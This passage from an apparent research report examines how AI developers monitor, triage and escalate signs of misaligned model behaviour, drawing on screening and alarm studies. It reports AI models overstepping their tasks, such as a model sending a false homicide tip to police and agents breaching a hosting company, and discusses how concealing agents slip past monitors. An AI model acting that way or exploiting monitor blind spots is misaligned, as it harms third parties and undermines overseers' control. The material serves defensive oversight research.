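Turcotte and colleagues built this kind of safeguard into AACT, which Sophos used to triage its customers' security alerts. For each alert, AACT calculates how often analysts have investigated similar ones over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. It does the same for alerts involving the same user or machine. A classifier uses these rates and a few other features to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. AACT closes alerts below a threshold and ranks the rest. It also sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise close, drawn from every category, and it does not train on its own closures.

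Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent from the sampled alerts. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert had also produced other alerts that AACT kept. Mislabelling by analysts caused both exceptions.

The paper doesn't make clear what the 1.36 per cent is a share of. If it is a share of the alerts that deserved investigation, and these made up 13 per cent of the total as in the researchers' original dataset, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts. If it is a share of all closed alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000. The difference matters more when real cases are rarer. If 1 in 10,000 alerts were real, a filter could discard every real case and still be wrong about only a tiny fraction of the alerts it closed.

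The analysts' decisions also served as the ground truth. If analysts habitually dismissed a real threat, AACT would learn to close such alerts, and most of those closures would count as correct in the sample. AACT had more than 160,000 investigated alerts to learn from, whereas an AI developer may have only a handful of confirmed cases of concealment. A security event also tends to set off several alerts, which gives the filter several chances to catch it, but concealment might appear in only one explanation.

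Language models can investigate alerts instead of predicting what an analyst would do. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA, an agent that gathers evidence about each alert before judging it. On 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attacks, AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attacks, while the best of five earlier approaches missed 40.4 per cent. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two most common types of attack but only one of the five from rarer types. Five alerts are too few to establish that AIDA is weak on rarer attacks, but the overall miss rate would not reveal such a weakness.

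Attacks were also far more common in this test than in ordinary work. AIDA wrongly kept about 1.2 per cent of harmless alerts, so if 0.01 per cent of alerts were true attacks, as at the security centre mentioned earlier, only about one in 120 of the alerts it kept would be real. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, or about $8,600 a day for the 79,000 daily alerts that Yang and colleagues recorded.

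### A randomised trial in breast screening

MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, is the strongest test of triage at low prevalence. Fewer than 1 per cent of the women had cancer, and researchers followed the women after screening to count the cancers it had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women.

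In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, software scored the mammograms from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If workload here means the number of readings, about 12 per cent of mammograms had two readers.

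| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload and detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a smaller gap in detection, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, which was not quite statistically significant.

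Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The AI-supported group had 12 per cent fewer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, and they narrowly did. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't show that triage reduces them.

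The difference in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The AI-supported group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably had counterparts in the standard group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. The sensitivity calculation left those cancers out. The expert panel considers the extra detections a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the interval-cancer rate is the better measure of what triage missed.

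At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The software decided whether one or two people would look, whereas AACT and Anthropic's filter also decided whether anyone would look at an item at all. MASAI is therefore good evidence for giving low-scoring items less human attention, but weaker evidence for giving them none. The software also marked suspicious areas, which may have helped a single radiologist do the work of two, so the trial can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks.

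In Norwegian screening data, the software version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had detected, but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the detected cancers and 44.5 per cent of the interval cancers, so it improved only on cancers that people were already finding. An AI developer that tests its filter only on cases its readers have caught could likewise improve its results without noticing that the filter still ranks missed cases low.

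A developer could copy MASAI's design by having one person look briefly at every flagged transcript and a second person read the highest-ranked ones. That is possible with a few hundred flags a week, but not with 10,000.

### AI agents as the first readers

Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with explanations of activations. Researchers have instead measured how well AI agents can use explanations to find something hidden in a model. Such an agent would act as another filter, since people would read its report rather than the explanations.

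Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about reward models from an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, and further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model, used various tools and each wrote a report. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two of the researchers had refined by grading 22 reports.

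Agents with a verbalizer but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method. The success rate was less than 3 per cent without a verbalizer, even when agents had other tools that look inside the model. Agents typically succeeded by triggering one of the odd habits, running the verbalizer on the reply and finding an explanation that identified the habit as a known reward-model bias.

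The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found the relevant information. They also extended an earlier grader's instructions to credit evidence from inside the model, which is the kind a verbalizer supplies. Both choices are reasonable, but an auditor investigating an unknown problem would not know which layer to read. The explanations also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search the documents about the Oxford study directly, the explanations did not help and were almost a distraction.

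Repeated attempts could raise the success rate. If ten agents each had an independent 13 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 75 per cent of the time. But somebody would then have to pick out one or two correct reports from the ten. The benchmark does not measure how often agents would accuse a harmless model, because the target always had a hidden objective.

Agents can also fail to use good evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. They tested whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, and then whether an agent using the tool could do so. Several tools did well on the first test but helped agents little. Agents often used a productive tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They also followed misleading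 outputs, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

Agents identified the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time through conversation alone. The best tools, which generated many varied prompts for the model, raised this above 50 per cent. Activation oracles were the most useful tools for examining the models' internals. They raised success from 0 to 88 per cent on one set of models trained to oppose AI regulation, but elsewhere their answers were sometimes too general or noisy to be useful. A developer that has agents read explanations before people do should therefore test what the agents report, because testing only the explanations would overstate how much evidence reaches a person.

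## Escalation: who is told, how fast, and who can act

A reader who recognises a real case can seldom do much about it. Organisations write escalation rules to raise the chance that someone acts on what the reader found ($s_4$ in the earlier formula). A rule defines which items to pass on (the trigger), how to rate their seriousness, who receives them and how soon. It should also state who may stop the system and how the reader will learn the outcome.

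### How each part can fail

| Part of the rule | A typical failure |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The definition leaves out the kind of harm that occurs |
| Severity level | So many items get the top level that it no longer shows what to read first |
| Recipient | The message reaches someone who is away or has no duty to act on it |
| Time limit | The clock starts at discovery, however late that is |
| Authority to stop | The person on duty sees the problem but needs permission to halt the job |
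| Feedback | The person who raised the item never hears what came of it |

A reporting trigger can exclude even a serious incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, but the rules there do not require an independent investigation, so even a report that reaches the right office can lead to little follow-up.

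A wider trigger would include near misses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines these as events that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It also recommends that developers establish severity scores for both, but lists such scores among the areas for future work. Until developers share a scale, one company may rate an alert as moderate when another would rate it as severe.

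There may also be no one to receive a report. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It did not put an official in charge of designing a process for receiving the reports until some days later.

Time limits are easy to meet if the clock starts late. In an incident described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and an outsider had to tip the company off. The time that matters is the sum

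$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{stop}},$$

where the terms are the time until a monitor or person notices the problem, the wait for a reviewer, the time the reviewer takes to decide, and the time needed to halt the system. A company can publish an impressive figure for any one of these while another takes weeks.

Software can stop a system before anyone has judged the case. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts the task, which is a minor problem in testing but a bigger one in the middle of a customer's work.

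Feedback takes the least effort of any part of the rule and is the easiest to leave out. A reader who has escalated twenty items and heard nothing cannot tell whether all twenty were harmless or nobody opened them, and either belief is a reason to escalate less.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the agents that write code for its own staff. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including its written reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and that more severe cases went to human reviewers within about 30 minutes. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests.

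A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for reviewers to read each one carefully, so alert fatigue is unlikely to be the main danger. The weak point is the problems that the monitor failed to flag.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rule of three puts the prevalence of top-severity cases below about 1 in 7 million sessions, provided the monitor would have caught every case. If it would have caught only a tenth of them, the bound rises to about 1 in 670,000. The missing 0.1 per cent of traffic could amount to 20,000 sessions, which were not a random sample because most came from custom or local setups.

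OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and others besides. This sounds like evidence of high sensitivity. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area from two separate catches. If the monitor finds $n_1$ cases, employees find $n_2$, and $m$ cases are in both sets, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

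When every employee report matches an alert, $m$ equals $n_2$ and the estimate is $n_1$, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. But the formula assumes that employees are no more likely to notice the cases the monitor catches than the ones it misses. That is probably false, because conspicuous cases are easier for both to detect.

Suppose there are 100 real cases, of which ten are obvious. Employees report those ten. The monitor catches the same ten, plus nine of the 90 subtle ones. Because the monitor caught every case the employees reported, the formula estimates a total of 19 cases, but the monitor's sensitivity is only 19 per cent. An agent that hides what it is doing would, almost by definition, be one of the subtle cases.

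OpenAI has since added automated steps before human response. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. It also lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which could reveal misses that employee reports cannot.

The company's later changes concern its ability to stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has gone online.

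For other problems, people can use a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so people aren't left relying on a stop button that has failed without their knowledge.

An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four actions in 35 seconds. It would take 180 in the half hour that OpenAI's March report allowed for a case to reach a person, and more while that person was deciding. Faster stopping therefore helps most when the decision is automatic, or when the reviewer on duty can order the stop without asking anyone.

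### Severity levels on drug warnings

Most escalation rules assign severity levels so that people respond more to the worst items. Hospitals have tested this with warnings about dangerous drug interactions. In the best-known comparison, Paterno and colleagues (2009) analysed a year of records from two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital displayed the warnings by severity, while the other displayed them all the same way.

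*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* recounts a comparison of two hospitals, one with severity levels on its warnings and one without. Prescribers accepted 100 per cent of the most severe warnings at the hospital with severity levels and 34 per cent at the other, but the 100 per cent reflects hard stops, which prescribers could not override. The results for moderately severe warnings are more informative. Prescribers accepted 29 per cent of these with severity levels and 10 per cent without.

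Even that difference might not come from the levels. Paterno and colleagues studied 71,350 warnings but only two hospitals, which could have differed in their patients, their prescribers' habits or their other software. More warnings from the same two hospitals would not help separate these explanations. A stronger test would introduce the levels at several hospitals in a random order and compare each hospital with its own earlier record.

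Labelling an alert severe does not guarantee a response. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 "very severe" warnings at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. One pair of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half of the warnings, and many false positives arose because the software checked too wide a time window or ignored the patient's test results. Anyone who saw that pair flagged as very severe several times a week would learn to trust the label less.

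Experts still recommend severity levels, but *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many there should be or what to call them. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares severity ratings in three drug databases, calls for a universal framework.

Explanations of a model's activations are harder to rate than drug interaction alerts. A drug interaction has known effects on the body, but a phrase about misleading a grader might reflect a plan, a passing association or a confabulation. A developer could rate how bad the behaviour would be separately from how strong the evidence is. With a single rating, a weak hint of sabotage and a well-documented minor lapse could both be rated "moderate", even though the hint needs an investigator and the lapse needs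 a bug report.

### Changing the limits on bedside alarms

Hospitals have also tried to reduce the number of alarms by changing the limits that trigger them or by waiting a few seconds to see whether the problem passes. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) had an observer record 1,214 alarms over 200 hours in an intensive-care unit. Staff did not respond to 77 per cent of them. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds, and the researchers calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed 67 per cent of the alarms that led to no action.

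Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the alarm settings on a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center, silencing minor warnings and requiring a nurse to acknowledge important heart-rate alarms. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent. But this was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, and the alarm count does not measure how many deteriorating patients the staff caught.

In a less encouraging randomised trial, Bonafide and colleagues (2018) assigned eight units of a children's hospital either to carry on as usual or to discuss, in regular safety meetings, how to reduce alarms from the patients who had the most. Patients whom staff discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than patients they did not discuss. But the meetings had no measurable effect across whole units, where the difference was only two alarms per patient per day, with a confidence interval from seven fewer to six more.

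The trial changed how staff dealt with alarms without imposing a new limit or delay on everyone, so it doesn't show whether a uniform change would work better. It does suggest that after fixing its noisiest rule, a developer should count alerts across the whole queue. Otherwise it could mistake a drop in that rule's alerts for a drop overall.

Delay is a problem in only some audits. Waiting does no harm when the transcript comes from a session that ended last week. When the agent is still running, the developer has to consider what it could do in the meantime, since a model can delete a database in a single action.

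### What a second reader adds

Escalation often serves as a second opinion. In an ordinary chain of command, though, a senior reviewer who sees only what a junior reader escalates can correct false alarms but not misses. Catching misses requires a second person to read items that the first one dismissed.

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each set of mammograms and send disagreements to an arbiter. Suppose each reader independently catches a share $s$ of real cases and the arbiter upholds a share $a$ of the real cases in dispute. The process then catches

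$$s^2 + 2s(1-s)a.$$

The same formula works for harmless items if $s$ is the readers' false-positive rate and $a$ is the share of disputed harmless items that the arbiter wrongly upholds. The table uses invented values. Each reader catches 70 per cent of real cases and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and the arbiter upholds 70 per cent of disputed real cases and 30 per cent of disputed harmless ones. In the third row, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict and copies it half the time.

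| Arrangement | Real cases escalated | Harmless items escalated | Harmless items the arbiter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 5% | none |
| Two independent readers and an arbiter | 78% | 3% | 10% |
| Second reader sees the first verdict, then an arbiter | 74% | 4% | 5% |
| Two independent readers, either of whom can escalate | 91% | 10% | none |

Copying another reader's verdict halves the arbiter's work, but it also loses half of what the second reader added. It makes agreement misleading too, because two matching verdicts may reflect only one person's judgement.

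Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared the two arrangements in a Dutch screening programme. The programme caught a larger share of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's verdict, but it also recalled more healthy women. In the example, independent reading produces fewer false alarms than copying, but it produces more if the arbiter upholds the flags on more than half of the disputed harmless items. A cautious arbiter could therefore explain the extra recalls in the Dutch programme.

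In the study of very severe drug warnings, pharmacists reviewed some of the warnings that prescribers had overridden, so these second readers knew the first verdict. They made a recommendation in 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2 per cent of those recommendations. Nearly all the other overrides may have been sensible, but pharmacists may also have hesitated to question a decision the prescriber had already made. The figures do not show how much each explanation contributed to the low rate of recommendations.

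Having two people read every explanation would double a workload that is already too large. A developer could reserve second readings for the top-ranked explanations and a random sample of dismissed ones, and hide the first verdict until the second reader has recorded their own. Two readers with the same training may still misread an explanation in the same way, which would make the true gain smaller than the formula gives.

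### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that involved inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form to say it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

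CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the incident more than two months after it happened. If so, Anthropic discovered it no earlier than 18 September, and at least 62 of the 81 days passed before anyone there knew there was anything to escalate. The company would then have taken at most 19 days to investigate, make internal decisions and notify the police.

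Most of the delay therefore came from not detecting the incident. A shorter deadline for telling outsiders could have cut some of the 19 days but none of the first 62. One plausible cause is that Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, which would explain why nobody noticed a single form submission. This is an inference from the company's general practice rather than an account of this run.

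Outside help was also unlikely. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that developers create channels for affected third parties to report incidents. Here the affected party didn't know it was affected. The spam label had limited the harm, but it had also kept the tip from the only people who might have questioned it.

A fast stop would not have made much difference either. Submitting a form takes one action, so the harm was complete before any reviewer could have opened an alert. The developer would have needed a rule that blocked such submissions in advance. A classifier for escapes and unexpected internet access might not have flagged the submission, since visiting real webpages was part of the task.

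Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the notice to the police, lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of behaviour. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. That is a fair description of the tip if only harm is considered, since no detective read it.

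A low-harm case can deserve quick escalation because similar behaviour may follow. A rule that ranked cases only by the harm done would put this one near the bottom, but it was not the only case of the behaviour. Hoefer describes another test in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website, in May and again in August. If someone had caught and escalated the May applications, Anthropic would have had a chance to prevent both the July tip and the August applications.

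### How readily to escalate

The argument for a low threshold is that a reader has only fragments of evidence and a senior reviewer can gather more. A junior auditor who sees one reference to deception may not know whether it means anything, but a senior reviewer can run the verbalizer at other tokens, check a different layer or question the model. This takes some of the senior reviewer's time, but no one will investigate further if the junior auditor dismisses the item.

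That time is limited, and delays grow faster than the workload. If escalated items arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day, and one reviewer can settle $\mu$ a day on average, a standard model of queues gives the average time from escalation to decision as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

A reviewer who can settle ten items a day and receives five will take an average of a fifth of a day to settle each one, including the wait. If nine arrive each day, the average is a full day, and at 9.8 it is five days. A lower threshold for escalation sends the reviewer more items, so it could catch more real cases but leave an agent running for longer in each of them. Reviewing urgent items first helps only if the severity levels are right. The senior reviewer also faces the same low prevalence of real cases and repeated false alarms as the junior ones.

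In the MERIT trial, Hillman and colleagues (2005) tested a low threshold for calling help. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or continue without one. Staff were to call the team whenever a patient met set criteria, such as an abnormal pulse or breathing rate. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

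This may be partly because staff did not follow the rule. They had called the team for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial also had limited power to detect a modest benefit, and some outcomes improved in both groups over time. It is therefore weak evidence against low thresholds themselves, but better evidence that setting a low threshold in a policy does not ensure that help reaches the people who need it, even when the number of calls nearly triples.

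A developer can set a different threshold for each action. By the earlier formula, an action is worthwhile when the odds that a case is real exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, wrongly pausing an agent does 1, and an unnecessary investigation does 50. If either action would prevent the harm of a miss, a reader should pause the agent when the chance of a real case exceeds about 0.1 per cent, and a full investigation should begin only above about 5 per cent.

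This favours letting the most junior reader pause an agent and reserving the senior reviewer's time for deciding what happens next. It only works if pauses cause little disruption. If paused jobs sit for days in a senior reviewer's queue, the harm from a false alarm rises above 1, and researchers will look for ways around the monitor, much as many Claude Code users switched off their permission prompts. The senior reviewer therefore needs a deadline for responding to a pause, after which either a second reviewer takes over or the agent stays off until someone answers. The right choice depends on the job, and the developer should make it before the first alert arrives.

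## Testing whether reviewers would catch a real case

A month without escalations may mean that a model did nothing dangerous, or that it did and the review process missed it. If the process catches each real case independently with probability $S$, the chance that $N$ real cases all go unreported is $(1-S)^N$. That chance is about 5 per cent for 58 cases when $S$ is 5 per cent, and 4 per cent for only two cases when $S$ is 80 per cent. A quiet month is therefore reassuring only if the developer knows that $S$ is high. The most direct way to measure $S$ is to insert known examples into the review queue as planted test cases.

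### How to plant a case

The developer first has to build test cases. For people who read explanations of activations, it can use transcripts from models trained to misbehave, such as the saboteurs made by Treutlein and colleagues, so that the verbalizer has real activations to describe. A handwritten explanation would lack the usual confabulations and omissions, and would probably be too easy to read.

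The set also needs harmless cases, because a reader who escalates everything would catch every dangerous one. In one exercise, Anthropic had people briefly review four models trained to be subtly misaligned, along with four comparison models. The reviewers found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models and milder problems in the comparison models. Without the comparison, it would have been hard to tell how much of the concern was specific to the misaligned models.

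The developer should insert the planted cases before the first-stage monitor. If the cases start in the readers' queue, the developer can't learn what the monitor and the filter miss.

Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Someone outside the review team can keep the list and check that the planted cases match ordinary items in format, date and length. That person also records how far each case gets and steps in before one shuts down real work or prompts a report to a regulator.

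Recording the stage at which each planted case is missed shows which stage to improve. Suppose a developer plants 40 cases. The monitor flags 36, the filter keeps 20, readers escalate 18 and someone acts on 17. Better training for the readers could prevent at most two of the 23 misses, while a better filter could prevent up to 16.

Readers should learn the result soon after they decide on a planted case. Feedback on every item would be a mistake, even if the developer knew the answers, because Caruso and colleagues found that constant feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets.

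### Anthropic's five transcripts

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* reports a small test of this kind. Staff took five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise, in which people act as attackers, and inserted them into a day of the company's own traffic. The second-stage pipeline surfaced four.

Four out of five is 80 per cent, but the true rate could be very different. The exact 95 per cent interval runs between two values of the true rate $p$. At the lower one, a result of four or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper one, a result of four or fewer would be equally unlikely:

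$$5p^4(1-p)+p^5 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.284, \qquad 1-p^5 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.995.$$

The filter might therefore pass on anything from about 28 to 99.5 per cent of such cases. More planted cases would narrow the range:

| Planted cases surfaced | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

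Even the wide interval is valid only if the five transcripts were independent examples of what a misaligned model would do. They came from a single exercise, so they may have resembled each other. They also arrived on the same day, in a pipeline that usually surfaces only about 30 summaries a week. Unlike a single real case, five attacks at once might have competed with each other for places among those summaries or made each other more conspicuous.

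It is also unclear where the fifth transcript was lost. An early version of the first-stage monitor had flagged four of the same five, and a later version flagged all five. Anthropic does not state which version was running during the insertion test. If it was the early one, the monitor, not the filter, may have missed the fifth transcript.

The test stopped once a summary reached a researcher. Anthropic does not report how many of the four the researcher recognised as dangerous or would have escalated. If 80 per cent of such cases surfaced and readers recognised 70 per cent of those, they would recognise 56 per cent of all cases. The company also had not tested the whole pipeline with transcripts designed to evade it, or evaluated how well its follow-up investigations detect misaligned behaviour. It expects those investigations to catch blatant misalignment but concedes that they may miss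 subtler kinds.

### What outsiders can judge

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies report most of the missing figures. Three of these correspond closely to factors in the earlier formula for overall sensitivity: the share of model output that monitors examine ($c$), the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review ($s_1 \times s_2$), and the share of those that reviewers escalate ($s_3$). An outsider with these figures would lack only $s_4$, the chance that escalation leads to action. GovAI also asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones.

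According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer through the full pipeline. The five-transcript test comes closest to measuring this, but it is too small to estimate that rate.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's evidence for METR, the independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from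 the public version also led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no new tests for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their judgement is good evidence that the published case for the monitoring is incomplete, but it doesn't provide a detection rate to replace Anthropic's.

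Independent evaluators working inside the company could test whether reviewers would catch a real case. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that such evaluators test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control. They mention a first pilot with OpenAI. Independent evaluators would also be well placed to keep the list of planted cases, since they have less reason than the people who built the filter to choose easy ones.

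### Threat images in real baggage

Airports have planted test cases in routine work for years. Many countries require threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results also identify screeners who need more training.

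That makes projection a well-established way to measure and train screeners, but it is less clear whether it directly improves their detection of real threats. Becker and colleagues say their laboratory work suggests it might. Projection also tests only the person at the screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners, from undercover tests at American airports in 2015. In those tests, investigators took mock weapons and explosives through the whole checkpoint, so a poor pat-down could also cause a miss.

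A hospital study gives better evidence that planting cases in ordinary work reveals misses that a separate test would not. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes adding 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, to a Boston clinic's normal workload over nine months. The clinic's radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers, while a group that read all 100 cases in one session missed 12 per cent. With 50 cancers, the 95 per cent interval for the clinic's miss rate is about 18 to 45 per cent, but a hospital that relied on the special session would probably have underestimated its miss rate.

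### Bursts of frequent targets

Planted cases might also improve detection by counteracting the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried bursts in which half the bags contained a weapon, and gave people feedback only during those bursts. This counteracted the effect but increased false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues attribute the improvement to a looser threshold. People used the bursts to estimate how common targets were, and still expected more of them after the bursts ended. The change persisted into later blocks of rare targets. Wolfe writes in Scientific American that the benefit lasts "at least for a while". Neither account shows that it lasts for days or weeks, so a developer could not assume that one training session a month would be enough.

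Becker and colleagues scattered the frequent targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of ordinary displays. Some students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, half containing a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered at random through the task, all containing a T. Both methods improved detection of Ts in the ordinary displays by about the same amount, with no measurable rise in false alarms.

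A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people. Detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent when there were planted targets. Misses in which people never looked at the target fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent of the displays that contained a target. People did not inspect more items before giving up, and they were no less likely to overlook a target they had looked at directly. They seem to have learned from the planted targets where to look.

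This is evidence for better search, although people may also have loosened their threshold somewhat. If the false-alarm rate started at 1 per cent and people's ability to tell targets from other items stayed the same, a looser threshold could have produced the whole gain in detection while raising false alarms to only about 1.8 per cent. A small experiment could miss a change of that size, so the eye movements are more informative than the false-alarm rates.

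In another experiment, the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. People searched for both Ts and Os, and when every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. An auditor who often sees planted examples of a model misleading a grader may therefore get better at noticing those but remain just as likely to miss sabotage.

The scattered version also used many planted targets, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. A developer with a queue of 1,000 alerts, two of them real cases, would have to add about 330 planted cases to reach 25 per cent. Measuring how well readers catch cases takes far fewer, so a developer might plant a few each week for measurement and use occasional bursts for training.

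An easier remedy, asking people to pick the item most like a target, looks less promising than it did earlier. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked people to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target. Auditors who pick the most worrying explanation in a transcript still have to decide whether it is a real case, though picking one first may make them read more of the text.

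### Where planted cases can mislead

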